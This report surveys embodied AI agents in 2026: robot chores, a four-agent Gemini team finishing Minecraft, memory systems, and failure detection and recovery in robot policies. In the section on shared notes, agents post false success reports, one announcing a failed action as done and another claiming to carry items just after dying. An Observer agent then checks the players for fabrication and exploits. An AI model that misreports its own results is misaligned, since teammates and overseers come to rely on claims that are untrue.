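By contrast, IF1001 finished putting dishes away in 26 of 30 attempts in the BEHAVIOR simulator. This comparison is loose because the chores and robots differ. IF1001 had learned from 200 demonstrations of that chore and had simple grippers, while the language models had five practice attempts and a more complicated hand.

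### Chores on real robots

Trials on real robots are smaller, and most cover only part of a chore. The Shanghai team tested its learned policy on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storing things, preparing food and using tools. The policy succeeded in 58% of 240 attempts, compared with 27% for π0.5. These short tasks do not require the robot to move between rooms or keep track of a chore for several minutes.

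*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested GPT-6 Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in only 9 of 23 attempts to navigate and search with a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

On real robots, Astra could not make up for mistakes simply by trying for longer. In one simulated benchmark, its success rate roughly tripled when it had up to ten times as many steps, but on real hardware, repeated attempts overheated motors and triggered safety stops. The team used a real Galaxea R1 Pro, the robot that BEHAVIOR simulates, to collect flowers, and both runs ended when its torso overheated. A single attempt to handle objects with a real G1 took more than an hour, about 90% of which the model spent thinking.

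Better control software can reduce these delays. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. New software let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Success rose from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10, the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost fell from $164 to $13.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, comes closest to showing a whole chore in a real, unfamiliar kitchen. Astra controlled a G1 robot using ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and a memory of where it had seen things. The robot gathered coffee bags onto the kitchen island and threw away cartons that had gone bad. When asked "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", it used stored images to find the medicine, which was out of view. Unlike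 the BEHAVIOR entries that use only codes, this robot had to work out from ordinary words what someone wanted. These demonstrations do not show how often it would succeed.

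## Can language-model agents carry a plan through Minecraft?

In October 2026, a team of four language-model agents finished Minecraft after 27 hours. Five months earlier, the best model in a controlled Minecraft benchmark had completed fewer than a quarter of tasks with two to four steps. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. The team also had more exact information about the world, acted through programs and could retry without limit.

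### Short tasks with unstated steps

A Minecraft task can be hard because the agent has to explore, or because the game has rules that a new player couldn't guess. Ju and colleagues tried to remove the second difficulty from MineExplorer. They took 3,382 single-step tasks from an existing collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether someone who had never played could work out each one from common sense. The 1,497 tasks that passed included mining iron ore, hunting a sheep and trading with a villager. Brewing a healing potion and building a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld, failed because nothing outside Minecraft resembles them.

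Language-model agents then combined these into longer tasks. One agent received ten random tasks, chose up to four that fitted together, and wrote the dependency graph and the incomplete command. Other agents built the scene, inspected it from the player's viewpoint, and checked for obscure game rules and errors in the graph. Human reviewers kept 813 of the 1,039 results. They rejected 11% of the single-step tasks and 34% of the four-step ones, which suggests that long tasks are hard to write as well as to solve.

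Each step has a milestone, a rule that software checks against the game state every tenth of a second of play. For example, the rule may require the agent to have a certain item, stand near and face a certain spot, or have entered a certain area. In one task, the agent must mine coal and trade with a villager for an iron helmet. Claude Opus 4.6 started on the coal after about two seconds but failed to collect it, walked off and got lost.

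Opus 4.6, the best of the 18 models tested, completed 77.69% of single-step tasks and 23.87% of multi-step ones. It met 55.04% of the milestones in the multi-step tasks. The last column of the table shows the pⁿ formula applied to the single-step rate.

| Steps in the task | Tasks completed | Milestones met | Expected from 0.7769ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 56.7% | 60.4% |
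| 3 | 20.7% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 53.4% | 36.4% |

The shortfall is already large at two steps. If the second step always depends on the first, the figures imply that Opus 4.6 completed the first step in about 81% of two-step tasks, roughly its success rate on single-step tasks. It went on to complete the second step in only about 40% of those cases.

More time would probably not have helped much. On the multi-step tasks it completed, Opus 4.6 used an average of 107 moves (about 11 seconds of play) out of the 1,800 allowed. Human reviewers most often attributed its failed milestones to navigation problems, such as failing to find or reach the target, and attributed only about a tenth to misunderstanding the goal.

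Ju and colleagues also conclude that models are better at perceiving the world than at reasoning about it, but their evidence is weak. They label each milestone with the abilities it requires, and an agent that meets the milestone gets credit for all of them. Opus 4.6's lower score for reasoning (52%, compared with 59% for perception) therefore shows only that milestones labeled as needing reasoning were harder to meet.

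Opus 4.6 may have had a slight advantage because it helped build the benchmark and the human reviewers watched its attempts when deciding which tasks to keep. Stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### From bare hands to the dragon

The October run tested a much longer plan. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) describe putting four agents in a new, randomly generated world. Their one-sentence goal was to start where players first appear and defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents could use any means within the rules and divide the work as they chose. In the terms used earlier, the goal was a terse command with a very long list of hidden prerequisites.

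The agents wrote short JavaScript programs that typically ran for about half a minute. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time and spent the rest waiting while the model read results, reasoned and wrote the next program. The team wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, and its players died 605 times.

| Step | Why the team needed it | First reached |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | To mine iron | 0 h 06 min |
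| Iron tools | To mine diamonds | 0 h 14 min |
| Nether portal | To enter the Nether | 1 h 42 min |
| Nether fortress | To find blazes, the monsters that carry blaze rods | 2 h 57 min |
| Ender pearls | To make Eyes of Ender | 3 h 06 min |
| Blaze rods | To make blaze powder, the other ingredient of the Eyes | 4 h 17 min |
| Eyes of Ender | To find and open the portal to the End, where the dragon lives | 10 h 43 min |
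| End portal opened | To enter the End | 13 h 17 min |
| Arrival in the End | To fight the dragon | 13 h 33 min |
| Ten crystals destroyed | To stop the dragon from healing | 26 h 34 min |
| Dragon defeated | | 27 h 14 min |

Two of the intervals in this table, from blaze rods to Eyes of Ender and from arriving in the End to destroying the crystals, took more than 19 of the 27 hours. The early steps went quickly, partly because the agents divided the work. Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick used the game's chat to propose roles, and another, auratian, replied with a different plan. They soon settled on one agent to gather supplies, one to mine diamonds, one to make tools and one to prepare the portal.

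The agents used their knowledge of the game to collect ender pearls, which monsters called Endermen drop. An Enderman teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall and cannot fit under a two-block ceiling. Three of the agents built shelters with ceilings that low, so they could attract Endermen without letting them in. After five and a half hours, the team had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

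### Three recoveries

Getting blaze powder out of the Nether took more than six hours, largely because the agents kept losing it. janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions. Another time, a Ghast, a flying monster that shoots fireballs, destroyed a pile of dropped items. auratian responded by posting a rule for the whole team of four, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix. It is unclear how many later losses the rule prevented.

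The next recovery saved the Eyes of Ender. When a player throws one, it flies toward the nearest stronghold, the underground structure that contains the End portal. A single throw gives only a direction. janesick threw two from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the lines crossed:

P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

Here P is where a throw starts, u is its direction and t is the distance along the line. One throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The lines crossed about 1,280 meters from that starting point, at (432, −1376), only 43 meters from the portal room.

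The team then had to carry the twelve Eyes there, but auratian drowned on the way with all of them, eight meters from a teammate called bulicame. Dropped items vanish after a few minutes, so auratian and janesick each sent bulicame the exact spot and the deadline. bulicame collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. If the Eyes had vanished, the team would have had to repeat the part of the plan that had just taken six hours, collecting twelve more pearls and more blaze powder from the Nether.

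The longest delay came in the End, where the dragon killed players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's state from the game and wrote rules, such as approaching only while it was perched. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four players jumped into the void so the game would reset it. They still made little progress, because crystals on ten tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health.

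auratian identified the problem about 21 hours into the run, more than seven hours after the team had reached the End. It also worked out how to get to the crystals: stack dirt beside a pillar, climb up and punch the crystal. The team destroyed all ten in four hours and 40 minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes after the last one. By then bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

Experienced players know to destroy the crystals first. Gemini 4 Argon had learned a great deal about Minecraft in training, so the agents probably failed to apply information already in the model. They recovered from the mistake only after spending hours repeating a fight they could not win.

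### Shared notes and false reports

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so over 27 hours the agents had to keep compressing their history. Each agent had private notes and shared another set with the team. They had general instructions to record lessons and save their current work and next steps, but none on what to write about Minecraft.

The agents also shared working code through their notes. Nineteen minutes into the run, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in how the software library crafts items. All four agents wrote programs containing a short function that corrects for it, 655 programs in total. More than half of all the programs referred to another safeguard, which stopped leftover code from a program that had run out of time. That code might otherwise have kept moving the player.

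Shared notes can also spread mistakes if agents report things that did not happen. One of auratian's programs announced a success in the chat although the action had failed. The announcement was apparently part of the program and ran without checking the result. auratian retracted it two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported that it was returning with twelve portions of blaze powder. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

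A fifth agent, the Observer, watched the run without playing. It had to check the players' claims against the record and report fabricated results or attempts to exploit flaws in the test. It found no such exploits. The game server logged the final victory, so it can be confirmed without relying on any agent's report.

The agents had a web-search tool, which makes it harder to be sure that they worked everything out without looking it up. Faldor and colleagues report that none of the programs made a network request and that neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions a web source. This is good evidence that the agents didn't search the web, but it is indirect, because an agent could have searched without using a game program.

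Before the victory, the four players processed 1.35 billion tokens of input and produced 16 million tokens of output in about 24,000 calls to the model. That would cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices or $1,040 at its standard prices. Including the Observer and a day of activity after the win, the total is $810 at introductory prices or $1,620 at standard prices.

### What the run leaves open

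The run shows that a team of agents can keep working toward one goal for more than a day, but it doesn't show how often a team would succeed. This was Faldor and colleagues' first launch, so they did not pick the best of several. But a team that succeeds in only one run in 20 could still have succeeded on the first.

The agents also avoided much of the difficulty of seeing and moving, because the software described their surroundings in text, including blocks hidden behind solid rock, and planned their routes. MineExplorer's agents had to work from images, and navigation was the most common cause of Opus 4.6's failures.

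On average, one of the players died every 2.7 minutes, but dying set the team back relatively little. A player that died came back to life and could try again, and the team kept everything it had built or stored in chests. As the retry arithmetic suggests, an agent with unlimited attempts can eventually complete even a very unreliable step. A household robot could not retry so freely, because the plates it broke would stay broken.

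Easy difficulty also helped, because monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. The goal was unambiguous, so the agents never had to find out what a user meant. A model that already knows Minecraft might do much worse in an unfamiliar game. MineExplorer, by contrast, filters out tasks that need such knowledge, so the two tests measure partly different abilities.

### How much help did other agents get?

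Two hobby projects had already produced agents that killed the dragon much faster and more cheaply. In the first, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty in just under four hours. Tom's Hardware reports that it died once, made 388 tool calls and cost about $93. It had 37 ready-made tools for high-level actions, whereas the Gemini agents had to write their own programs for anything more complicated than the library's basic actions.

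The second project beat Minecraft's final boss in only 8 minutes and 43 seconds. According to ASCII.jp's *AIがマイクラのラスボスを8分43秒で討伐 「考えるAstra」と「即断するJev」の分業が面白い* (2026), the engineer Ronak Malde combined GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a model built to choose quickly from a list of options. Astra set the goals, and Jev picked actions such as moving, digging or attacking. Astra planned in the background, so the player could keep moving. But Malde had already done much of the exploring and planning by choosing the world and route and supplying known coordinates. Malde also set the game to Peaceful, which removes most of the danger from monsters.

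| Run | Help the agents received | Time | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Exact text descriptions, route planning, Easy difficulty | 27 h 14 min | $520 |
| Minecraft, Claude Opus 5 | 37 high-level tools | 3 h 56 min | $93 |
| Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra with Jev | Chosen world and route, known coordinates, Peaceful difficulty | 8 min 43 s | $0.97 |
| Portal, GPT-6 Astra | Player's position, game paused while the model reasons | about 24 h | $571 |
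| World of Warcraft, first zone, GPT-6 Astra | Server messages, quest data, navigation maps | 40 min | not stated |

(Costs are at published prices, which for Gemini were introductory.)

In the three Minecraft runs, the agents that received more ready-made help finished sooner. The models and difficulty settings also differed, so the runs don't show how much time the help saved. Still, the Opus 5 agent died once on a harder setting, while the Gemini players died 605 times, which suggests good tools can prevent many mistakes.

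GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal, a first-person puzzle game, is better evidence about vision. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model worked from screenshots and the player's position. The game stayed paused while Astra reasoned, and an edited video without those pauses lasts about two hours. Astra completed the game in 3,336 tool calls. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who ran the experiment, says it should not count as a benchmark.

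Portal also demands less long-term planning than Minecraft. Its puzzles come in a fixed order, and a mistake in one room doesn't ruin a later one. Walkthroughs have been online since 2007, so many of the solutions may have been in the model's training data.

Astra played World of Warcraft on a private server without images, relying on the messages the server sent to track the game world, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*. It took the locations of characters and quests from the server's files and found routes with the server's navigation maps. Astra completed every quest in the starting zone for orcs in 40 minutes without dying. It planned sensibly, completing prerequisite quests first and picking up two quests for the same cave at once. But an ordinary player would have had to explore to learn what Astra read from files, and the run covered only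 the first zone of a very large game.

### How much does memory contribute?

None of these runs shows how much an agent's notes helped, because there was no matching run without notes. Su, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, using single agents that received camera images as well as text such as their position and inventory.

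The system keeps the agent's memory in ordinary files and folders. Software saves the images, actions and results from each stretch of play, and adds a line to an index with the time, place, action and outcome. The agent writes other files containing facts, reusable procedures and its current plan. It can search the index, for example by coordinates, and then open the original image. In one case, an agent recorded a pale animal on a hillside, enlarged the stored image and saw that it was a wolf, not a sheep, so it left the animal alone and looked elsewhere for food.

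The agents had two tasks. The diamond task had ten milestones, from collecting a log to obtaining a diamond, and a limit of 12,000 steps. The dragon task had 24 milestones and a limit of 36,000 steps, about half an hour at Minecraft's normal rate of 20 steps per second. When an agent died, it lost its inventory and all its changes to the world, but kept its memory. The table gives the average number of milestones reached over three worlds.

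| Memory | GPT-6 Astra: diamond | GPT-6 Astra: dragon | Claude Opus 5: diamond | Claude Opus 5: dragon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None that persists | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Searchable text log (PRO-LONG) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Stored images and notes (VISTA) | 9.7 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Filesystem memory | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |

Memory made a large difference, and Astra benefited more than Opus 5. The two models did about equally well on the dragon task without memory, but Astra was almost six milestones ahead when both had filesystem memory. A plain text log alone provided most of the gain on the diamond task and about half of Astra's gain on the dragon task.

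No agent killed the dragon. With filesystem memory, Astra reached the Nether in all three worlds but never killed a blaze. This doesn't mean Astra was less capable than the Gemini team, which had no time limit and took an hour and 42 minutes just to open its Nether portal.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of memory because the agent without it also lacked a summary of its recent actions and a map of where it had been, which the other three versions received at every turn. Only the filesystem version had persistent storage for executable procedures, which partly explains its lead over the other two memory systems.

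It is also uncertain which parts of the system matter. Astra's dragon score fell from 16.0 to 9.7 when Su and colleagues removed the stored images, to 9.3 when they replaced the index with a plain log, and to 9.0 when they stopped the agent from consolidating its experience into general knowledge. All three are below the 11.0 that Astra scored with PRO-LONG, a simpler system that stores no images. The parts may work only in combination, or three runs per version may be too few to measure their separate effects.

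Another experiment tested what kind of memory helps by giving new agents none, some or all of the memory of an agent that had explored the same world. The new agents had to find and mine iron, diamond or gold. They succeeded in 1 of 12 attempts with no inherited memory and in 11 of 12 with all of it. Agents whose inherited memory stopped before the earlier agent found the ore did no better than those with none, so a long record of exploration was of little use unless it included finding the ore.

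Saved procedures had a smaller but more general effect. Agents that inherited programs from an earlier task needed 30% fewer steps to make an iron shield, 26% fewer to cook meat and 7% fewer to climb out of a deep hole. All agents completed their tasks with or without inherited programs. One agent traced a death in lava to an inherited procedure and disabled it. The procedure had released the "sneak" key, which keeps a player from walking off an edge.

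Simply showing the model more past images has limited value. In MineExplorer, Opus 4.6 completed 23% of all tasks when it received only the latest image, 41% with up to 20 images and 38% with up to 50. Ju and colleagues suggest that old images distract the model from the current situation. A searchable memory avoids this because the agent opens only the images it selects. It can also be cheaper. In single runs of the dragon task with Opus 5, the agent with filesystem memory cost $108 and the one without cost $969, partly because the latter called the model almost twice as often.

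The Gemini team's progress also remained in the world when an agent died, an advantage that Su and colleagues' agents lost with each death. The pearls were still in a chest, the bridge still crossed the lava and the portal was still open. An agent could use the bridge after dying even if it had forgotten how the team built it.

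## Can agents notice their own failures and recover?

Robot policies seldom recover from their own mistakes without help. In a study of a low-cost robot arm, the best of four policies recovered in 8 of 26 cases. Extra software that detects and repairs errors raises success, but mostly in tests where the errors are easy to undo.

Recovery takes four steps. Suppose a robot reaches for a mug to put it on a shelf and knocks it over. The robot must first notice that its gripper is empty, by comparing the movement's intended and actual results. It must then diagnose the problem, because it needs a different grasp if the mug is on its side and a different view if the mug has rolled behind the kettle. Next, it must correct the problem, possibly with a skill the original task never required, such as standing a mug upright. Finally, it must resume the task at the right point, with the scene in a state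 its policy can handle.

A failure at any step can waste the others, which may be why the rescue monitor in the BEHAVIOR Challenge brought no measurable gain.

### How often policies recover unaided

Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, tested four policies on a cheap robot arm whose imprecise joints cause many errors without anyone staging them. The tasks were to move a pen, put a pen in a holder, pack snacks into a box and sort colored blocks. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 20 times, for 320 attempts in all. They define a recovery opportunity as a failure during an attempt, such as a dropped snack, and a recovery as the policy restoring a workable state and continuing the task without help.

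| Policy | Attempts completed | Opportunities | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.25% | 26 | 8 | 30.77% |
| Wall-X | 51.25% | 39 | 8 | 20.51% |
| ACT | 33.75% | 31 | 2 | 6.45% |
| SmolVLA | 32.5% | 31 | 1 | 3.23% |

(ACT is an older imitation-learning network that has no language model. The others are VLAs.)

The samples are small, so the difference between π0.5 and Wall-X could easily be chance. Deciding what counted as an opportunity to recover also seems to have involved some judgment, since ACT failed 53 attempts but had only 31 opportunities. Recovery also varied widely by task, with π0.5 recovering in 6 of 12 cases when packing snacks and in none of 8 when sorting blocks.

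In many attempts, the robot did not notice that a step had failed. In 52 of ACT's 53 failed attempts, it acted at some point as if a failed step had worked, for instance by carrying an empty gripper toward the target. π0.5 did this in 16 of its 35 failed attempts.

Even a modest recovery rate is valuable on a long task. If a robot that succeeds at 80% of subtasks also recovers from 31% of its errors, its chance of completing seven subtasks in a row rises from 21% to 35%.

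*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after an error in simulation. The researchers ran several policies on 130 LIBERO tasks without introducing any disturbances and recorded the failed runs. A vision-language model located the moment each run went wrong and classified the error, and people checked its work. The researchers kept 2,178 scenarios from which a robot could still complete the task, and they call each one an opportunity.

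A test restarts the simulator from the saved failure, with loose objects shifted by up to 2 centimeters and the gripper open or closed. The policy then has 520 steps to complete the original task. The table gives unweighted averages over the four task suites.

| What recovery requires | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | Average of six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the action | The gripper missed, but the object has not moved | 48% | 33% |
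| Adapting the action | A moka pot has fallen over and needs a different grasp | 26% | 22% |
| Restoring an object first | A failed grasp has pushed a bowl out of position | 14% | 14% |
| Clearing an obstacle first | A bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | 5% | 3% |

OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of LIBERO tasks from the normal starting positions. From the saved failures, it completed 23.0%. (One passage of the paper gives 20.8%, but the scores for the four suites average 23.0%.)

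These rates can't be compared with those from the SO-101 arm. LIBERO-Recover excludes errors that can't be fixed, which makes recovery look easier. But it draws on runs that ended in failure, so it probably leaves out many slips that a policy corrected immediately. A policy that restarts with its gripper closed also faces a problem it would rarely meet in an ordinary run.

### Why clean demonstrations leave a policy lost

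A policy trained by imitation learns what to do in the situations its demonstrations contain. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recova* that most VLA training data consist of successful runs from standard starting positions. Such data may include many examples of lifting an upright mug but none of lifting one lying on its side. After an error, the policy must still act, and it often takes the action that would have come next if nothing had gone wrong.

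One error can therefore spoil the rest of a run. Suppose a robot makes T decisions and has a small probability ε of a mistake at each. If it never recovers, a mistake at step t spoils all the steps that follow, and the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

εT² / 2

If the robot instead recovers within k steps, the number is only about

εTk

An agent that makes 200 decisions, with one mistake per thousand, spoils about 20 steps on average if it cannot recover and about one if it recovers in five steps. Without recovery, the number of spoiled steps grows with the square of the task's length.

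A policy that keeps trying can also make the scene worse. In one LIBERO-Recover run, a robot had to stack one bowl on another. The researchers saved the scene every 20 steps and restarted the same policy, GR00T N1.5, from each saved state. The policy could finish the task from the two states saved before the error, but from none of those saved after it.

Policies recovered from failures less often as the number of actions they carried out between observations rose from 4 to 32. Giving OpenVLA-OFT earlier images as well as the current one raised its recovery rate from 23.0% to 26.8%, perhaps because it could compare the current scene with earlier ones.

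One remedy is to train agents on demonstrations of recovery. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four people take over from saved failures and record 3,184 recoveries, which made up 40% of the images in a new training set. The recovery rate rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 23.0% to 25.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Success from normal starting positions barely changed, from 86.5% to 87.2% for GR00T N1.5 and from 97.1% to 96.6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

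OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on ordinary runs, but GR00T N1.5 still failed more than one in eight of them. One likely reason for the poor transfer is that the recovery tests begin after the error. In an ordinary run, the policy is in the middle of a movement when something goes wrong, and it has to respond to the change itself.

### Noticing an error before the task ends

A single image often cannot show that a robot has failed. A mug on the table is normal before the robot tries to lift it and a bad sign afterward. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, therefore built a failure detector on a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. The detector works in three stages:

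1. **Prediction.** Before each burst of movement, the world model receives the last eight camera frames and the actions the policy has planned. It predicts the near future as a list of 1,408 numbers that summarize the scene, which is easier than predicting every pixel.
2. **Scoring.** A small network reads all the predictions so far and produces a failure score between 0 and 1. Its training data consist of whole runs labeled only by their final outcome, so nobody has to mark when an error occurred. Every moment of a failed run counts as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong. Since those early moments look much the same in successful runs, the network can learn to react to what comes later.
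3. **Alarm.** A threshold converts the score into a yes-or-no alarm. The researchers set it by conformal prediction, the method that KnowNo uses to decide when to ask a question.

The threshold varies over the course of the run:

δ_t = μ_t + qσ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful calibration runs at time t, and σ_t measures how much their scores vary. The researchers find the maximum of (score − μ_t) / σ_t over each of these runs, then choose q so that a share 1 − α of the maxima fall below it. The alarm goes off the first time a new run's score reaches δ_t. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, no more than about a share α of successful runs should ever set it off.

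Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight on three sets of simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. An alarm that didn't depend on the robot's behavior would score 0.50.

| Tasks | Average length of a successful run | Foresight | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 steps | 0.94 | 0.88 |
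| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 steps | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Four BEHAVIOR chores | 8,557 steps | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The BEHAVIOR runs last almost five minutes of simulated time and use the policy that won the 2025 challenge. On these runs, Foresight had its largest lead, although its accuracy was at its lowest.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often successful runs set off the alarm. They give only the target false-alarm rate, α, that produced the best balanced accuracy. For the BEHAVIOR chores, that target was 0.20 and the balanced accuracy was 0.78. If the actual false-alarm rate was also 20%, the alarm detected about 76% of failures.

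For the other two sets of tasks, the target was 0.02, which is too optimistic. According to the published data splits, ManiSkill-Long had only about ten successful runs for calibration. Even with a threshold above all ten, a new successful run has about a 1 in 11 chance (0.09) of exceeding it.

The results also don't show how much warning the alarm gives, because balanced accuracy counts an alarm in the last second the same as one that leaves time to act. In an encouraging example on the project page, *Foresight*, a robot fails to grasp the first of two hot dogs and the alarm goes off early in the run, but one example can't show how typical that is.

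The detector can also mistake a recovery for a failure. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a real arm running π0.5 and tested it on ACT, it rated a failed run as more likely to be a failure than a successful one 94% of the time. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, the figure was 56%, little better than chance. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses one toy, picks up the other and then returns for the first, which ACT seldom does. A detector trained on ACT would therefore see few successful second tries and might not learn to recognize them.

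### Three ways to correct an error

A robot that detects a failure still has to work out what to do next. Liu, Cheng and colleagues cite REFLECT (2023) as an early system that explains a robot's failures using a summary of its experience. Newer systems differ in how they use a diagnosis to guide the robot's movements.

The simplest approach to recovery leaves the policy unchanged and gives it a different command. In *VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a small network monitors the cameras, the joint positions and the robot's recent actions to estimate the risk of failure and the stage of the task, such as grasping or placing. If the risk stays above a threshold for four checks in a row, the system cancels the planned movements and adds a recovery instruction for that stage to the original command. The same π0.5 policy then follows the longer command for up to 100 actions before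 the system restores the original.

Song and colleagues disturbed simulated LIBERO tasks by adding noise to the robot's actions and moving the object or the goal by 10 centimeters. With all three disturbances at once, success rose from 70.9% to 80.2%. Averaged over five conditions, including undisturbed runs, it rose from 81.1% to 86.9%. In 120 attempts with a real robot, it rose from 82.5% to 88.3%, a difference of seven attempts, which could be due to chance.

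It is unclear how much the recovery instructions contributed. As described earlier, Park and colleagues found that VLAs did no better with correct advice than with the opposite advice. VLA-Corrector also discards outdated movements, observes the scene more often during a recovery and may give the robot extra time. Any of these could help even if the policy ignores the new instruction. Repeating the test with an irrelevant sentence in place of the recovery instruction would separate the instruction's effect from the others.

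*ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot's options at regular intervals instead of waiting for a failure detector to trigger. There are up to three options: carrying on, moving the head camera and asking the policy for new actions, or planning a fresh grasp at the object's current position. A world model predicts where each option would lead after 64 steps. A second network estimates how far the task would have progressed by then, and the robot carries out the option with the highest estimate. The researchers trained both networks by trying every available option from the same simulated state.

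ForkCast was tested with π0.5 on five tabletop tasks. In some runs the object slipped 4 centimeters, and in others a thin pillar hid it from the camera.

| Method | Undisturbed | Slip | Hidden object | Both disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Camera moves on a fixed schedule | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| New grasps on a fixed schedule | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
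| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Best option, found by trying all of them | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The last row shows that ForkCast chose nearly as well as possible. Even a system that knew which option would make the most progress succeeded in less than a third of the disturbed runs, so most of the remaining improvement depends on better repairs. Fresh grasps also raised success in undisturbed runs, which suggests that some of ForkCast's benefit comes from having a second, more reliable way to pick things up. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because each method had only 60 disturbed runs.

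ForkCast is slow for a robot that has to react quickly. Prediction and scoring take about 1.4 seconds per decision, and the robot must move its camera to collect alternative views before it can compare the options.

Recova trains one policy to do the task and a separate recovery policy to repair the scene. A code-writing agent first builds a simulated copy of the real workstation and practices there. When an attempt fails, the agent names the repair, for example "push the stuck ring down", and develops a program to carry it out. Successful repairs become training data for the recovery policy.

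On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors four cameras. If it detects a disturbed scene, it names a repair for the recovery policy to attempt. The model then compares the scene with images from the start and checks whether the task can continue. If so, the robot returns to its home position and the task policy tries again. If the recovery policy has not learned the repair, or the repair fails, a person demonstrates it by remote control. The demonstration becomes training data, so the robot may be able to handle the same problem alone next time.

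Liu, Cheng and colleagues tested recovery skills for a robot on four tasks: packing a pencil box, stacking rings on a peg, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. The original task policy succeeded in 23.8% of 80 attempts. Further training on the robot's own successes and on human demonstrations raised the success rate to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

Most of the gain therefore came from improving the task policy, while the recovery skills added eight successes in 80 attempts. They helped most with the rings and the pencil box, where one misplaced piece blocks everything that follows. It would be useful to compare them with retrying without any repair, because earlier results show that a retry alone sometimes succeeds after a failure.

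The robot also needed less human help as it learned. On the tile-drawing task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth.

The table compares the three systems by the share of failures each removed. For Recova, the baseline is the task policy after its further training.

| System | Test | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Failures removed |
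|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Corrector | Simulation, three disturbances at once | 70.9% | 80.2% | 32% |
| ForkCast | Simulation, slip or hidden object | 13.3% | 30.0% | 19% |
| Recova | Real robot, no staged disturbance | 77.5% | 87.5% | 44% |

The tests differ too much to rank the results, but Recova's is notable because its failures arose on their own and it ran on real hardware. It also required the most preparation, including a simulated copy of the workstation and people to demonstrate repairs.

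### When a false alarm costs more than an error

An alarm can lower success by interrupting runs that were going well. Let f be the share of runs that would fail, d the share of those that the alarm detects, and r the chance that the repair then works. Let a be the share of good runs that set off the alarm, and h the chance that the interruption ruins one of them. The change in success is

fdr − (1 − f)ah

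A failure detector that helps an unreliable robot may harm a reliable one. For Foresight on the BEHAVIOR chores, the estimates are d = 0.76 and a = 0.20, and we assume that repairs work 30% of the time. If half of all runs would fail, repairs add 11 percentage points to the success rate, and the detector is worthwhile even if half of its false alarms ruin a good run. If only 5% would fail, repairs add about one point. Five out of six alarms are then false, and the detector does net harm if more than 6% of those false alarms ruin a good run.

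The harm an interruption does depends on what the robot does next. ForkCast's scheduled camera moves lowered success on undisturbed tasks from 16 of 30 runs to 11. VLA-Corrector's alarm was false about a fifth of the time, but success on undisturbed tasks did not fall (93.7% without the alarm, 94.1% with it). After a false alarm, the same policy simply continued the same task with a longer command.

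### Errors that cannot be undone

The agent could recover from most of its deaths in the Minecraft run by trying again, but trying again cannot fix a broken plate. In a kitchen, the alarm has to come before the damage, so the missing figures on warning time matter.

Predicting the future could help a robot avoid such errors, but only if its measure of progress reflects them. For most tasks, ForkCast's training measures progress by how close the object is to its goal, so a cup on the mat scores the same whether it is upright or on its side, whole or cracked.

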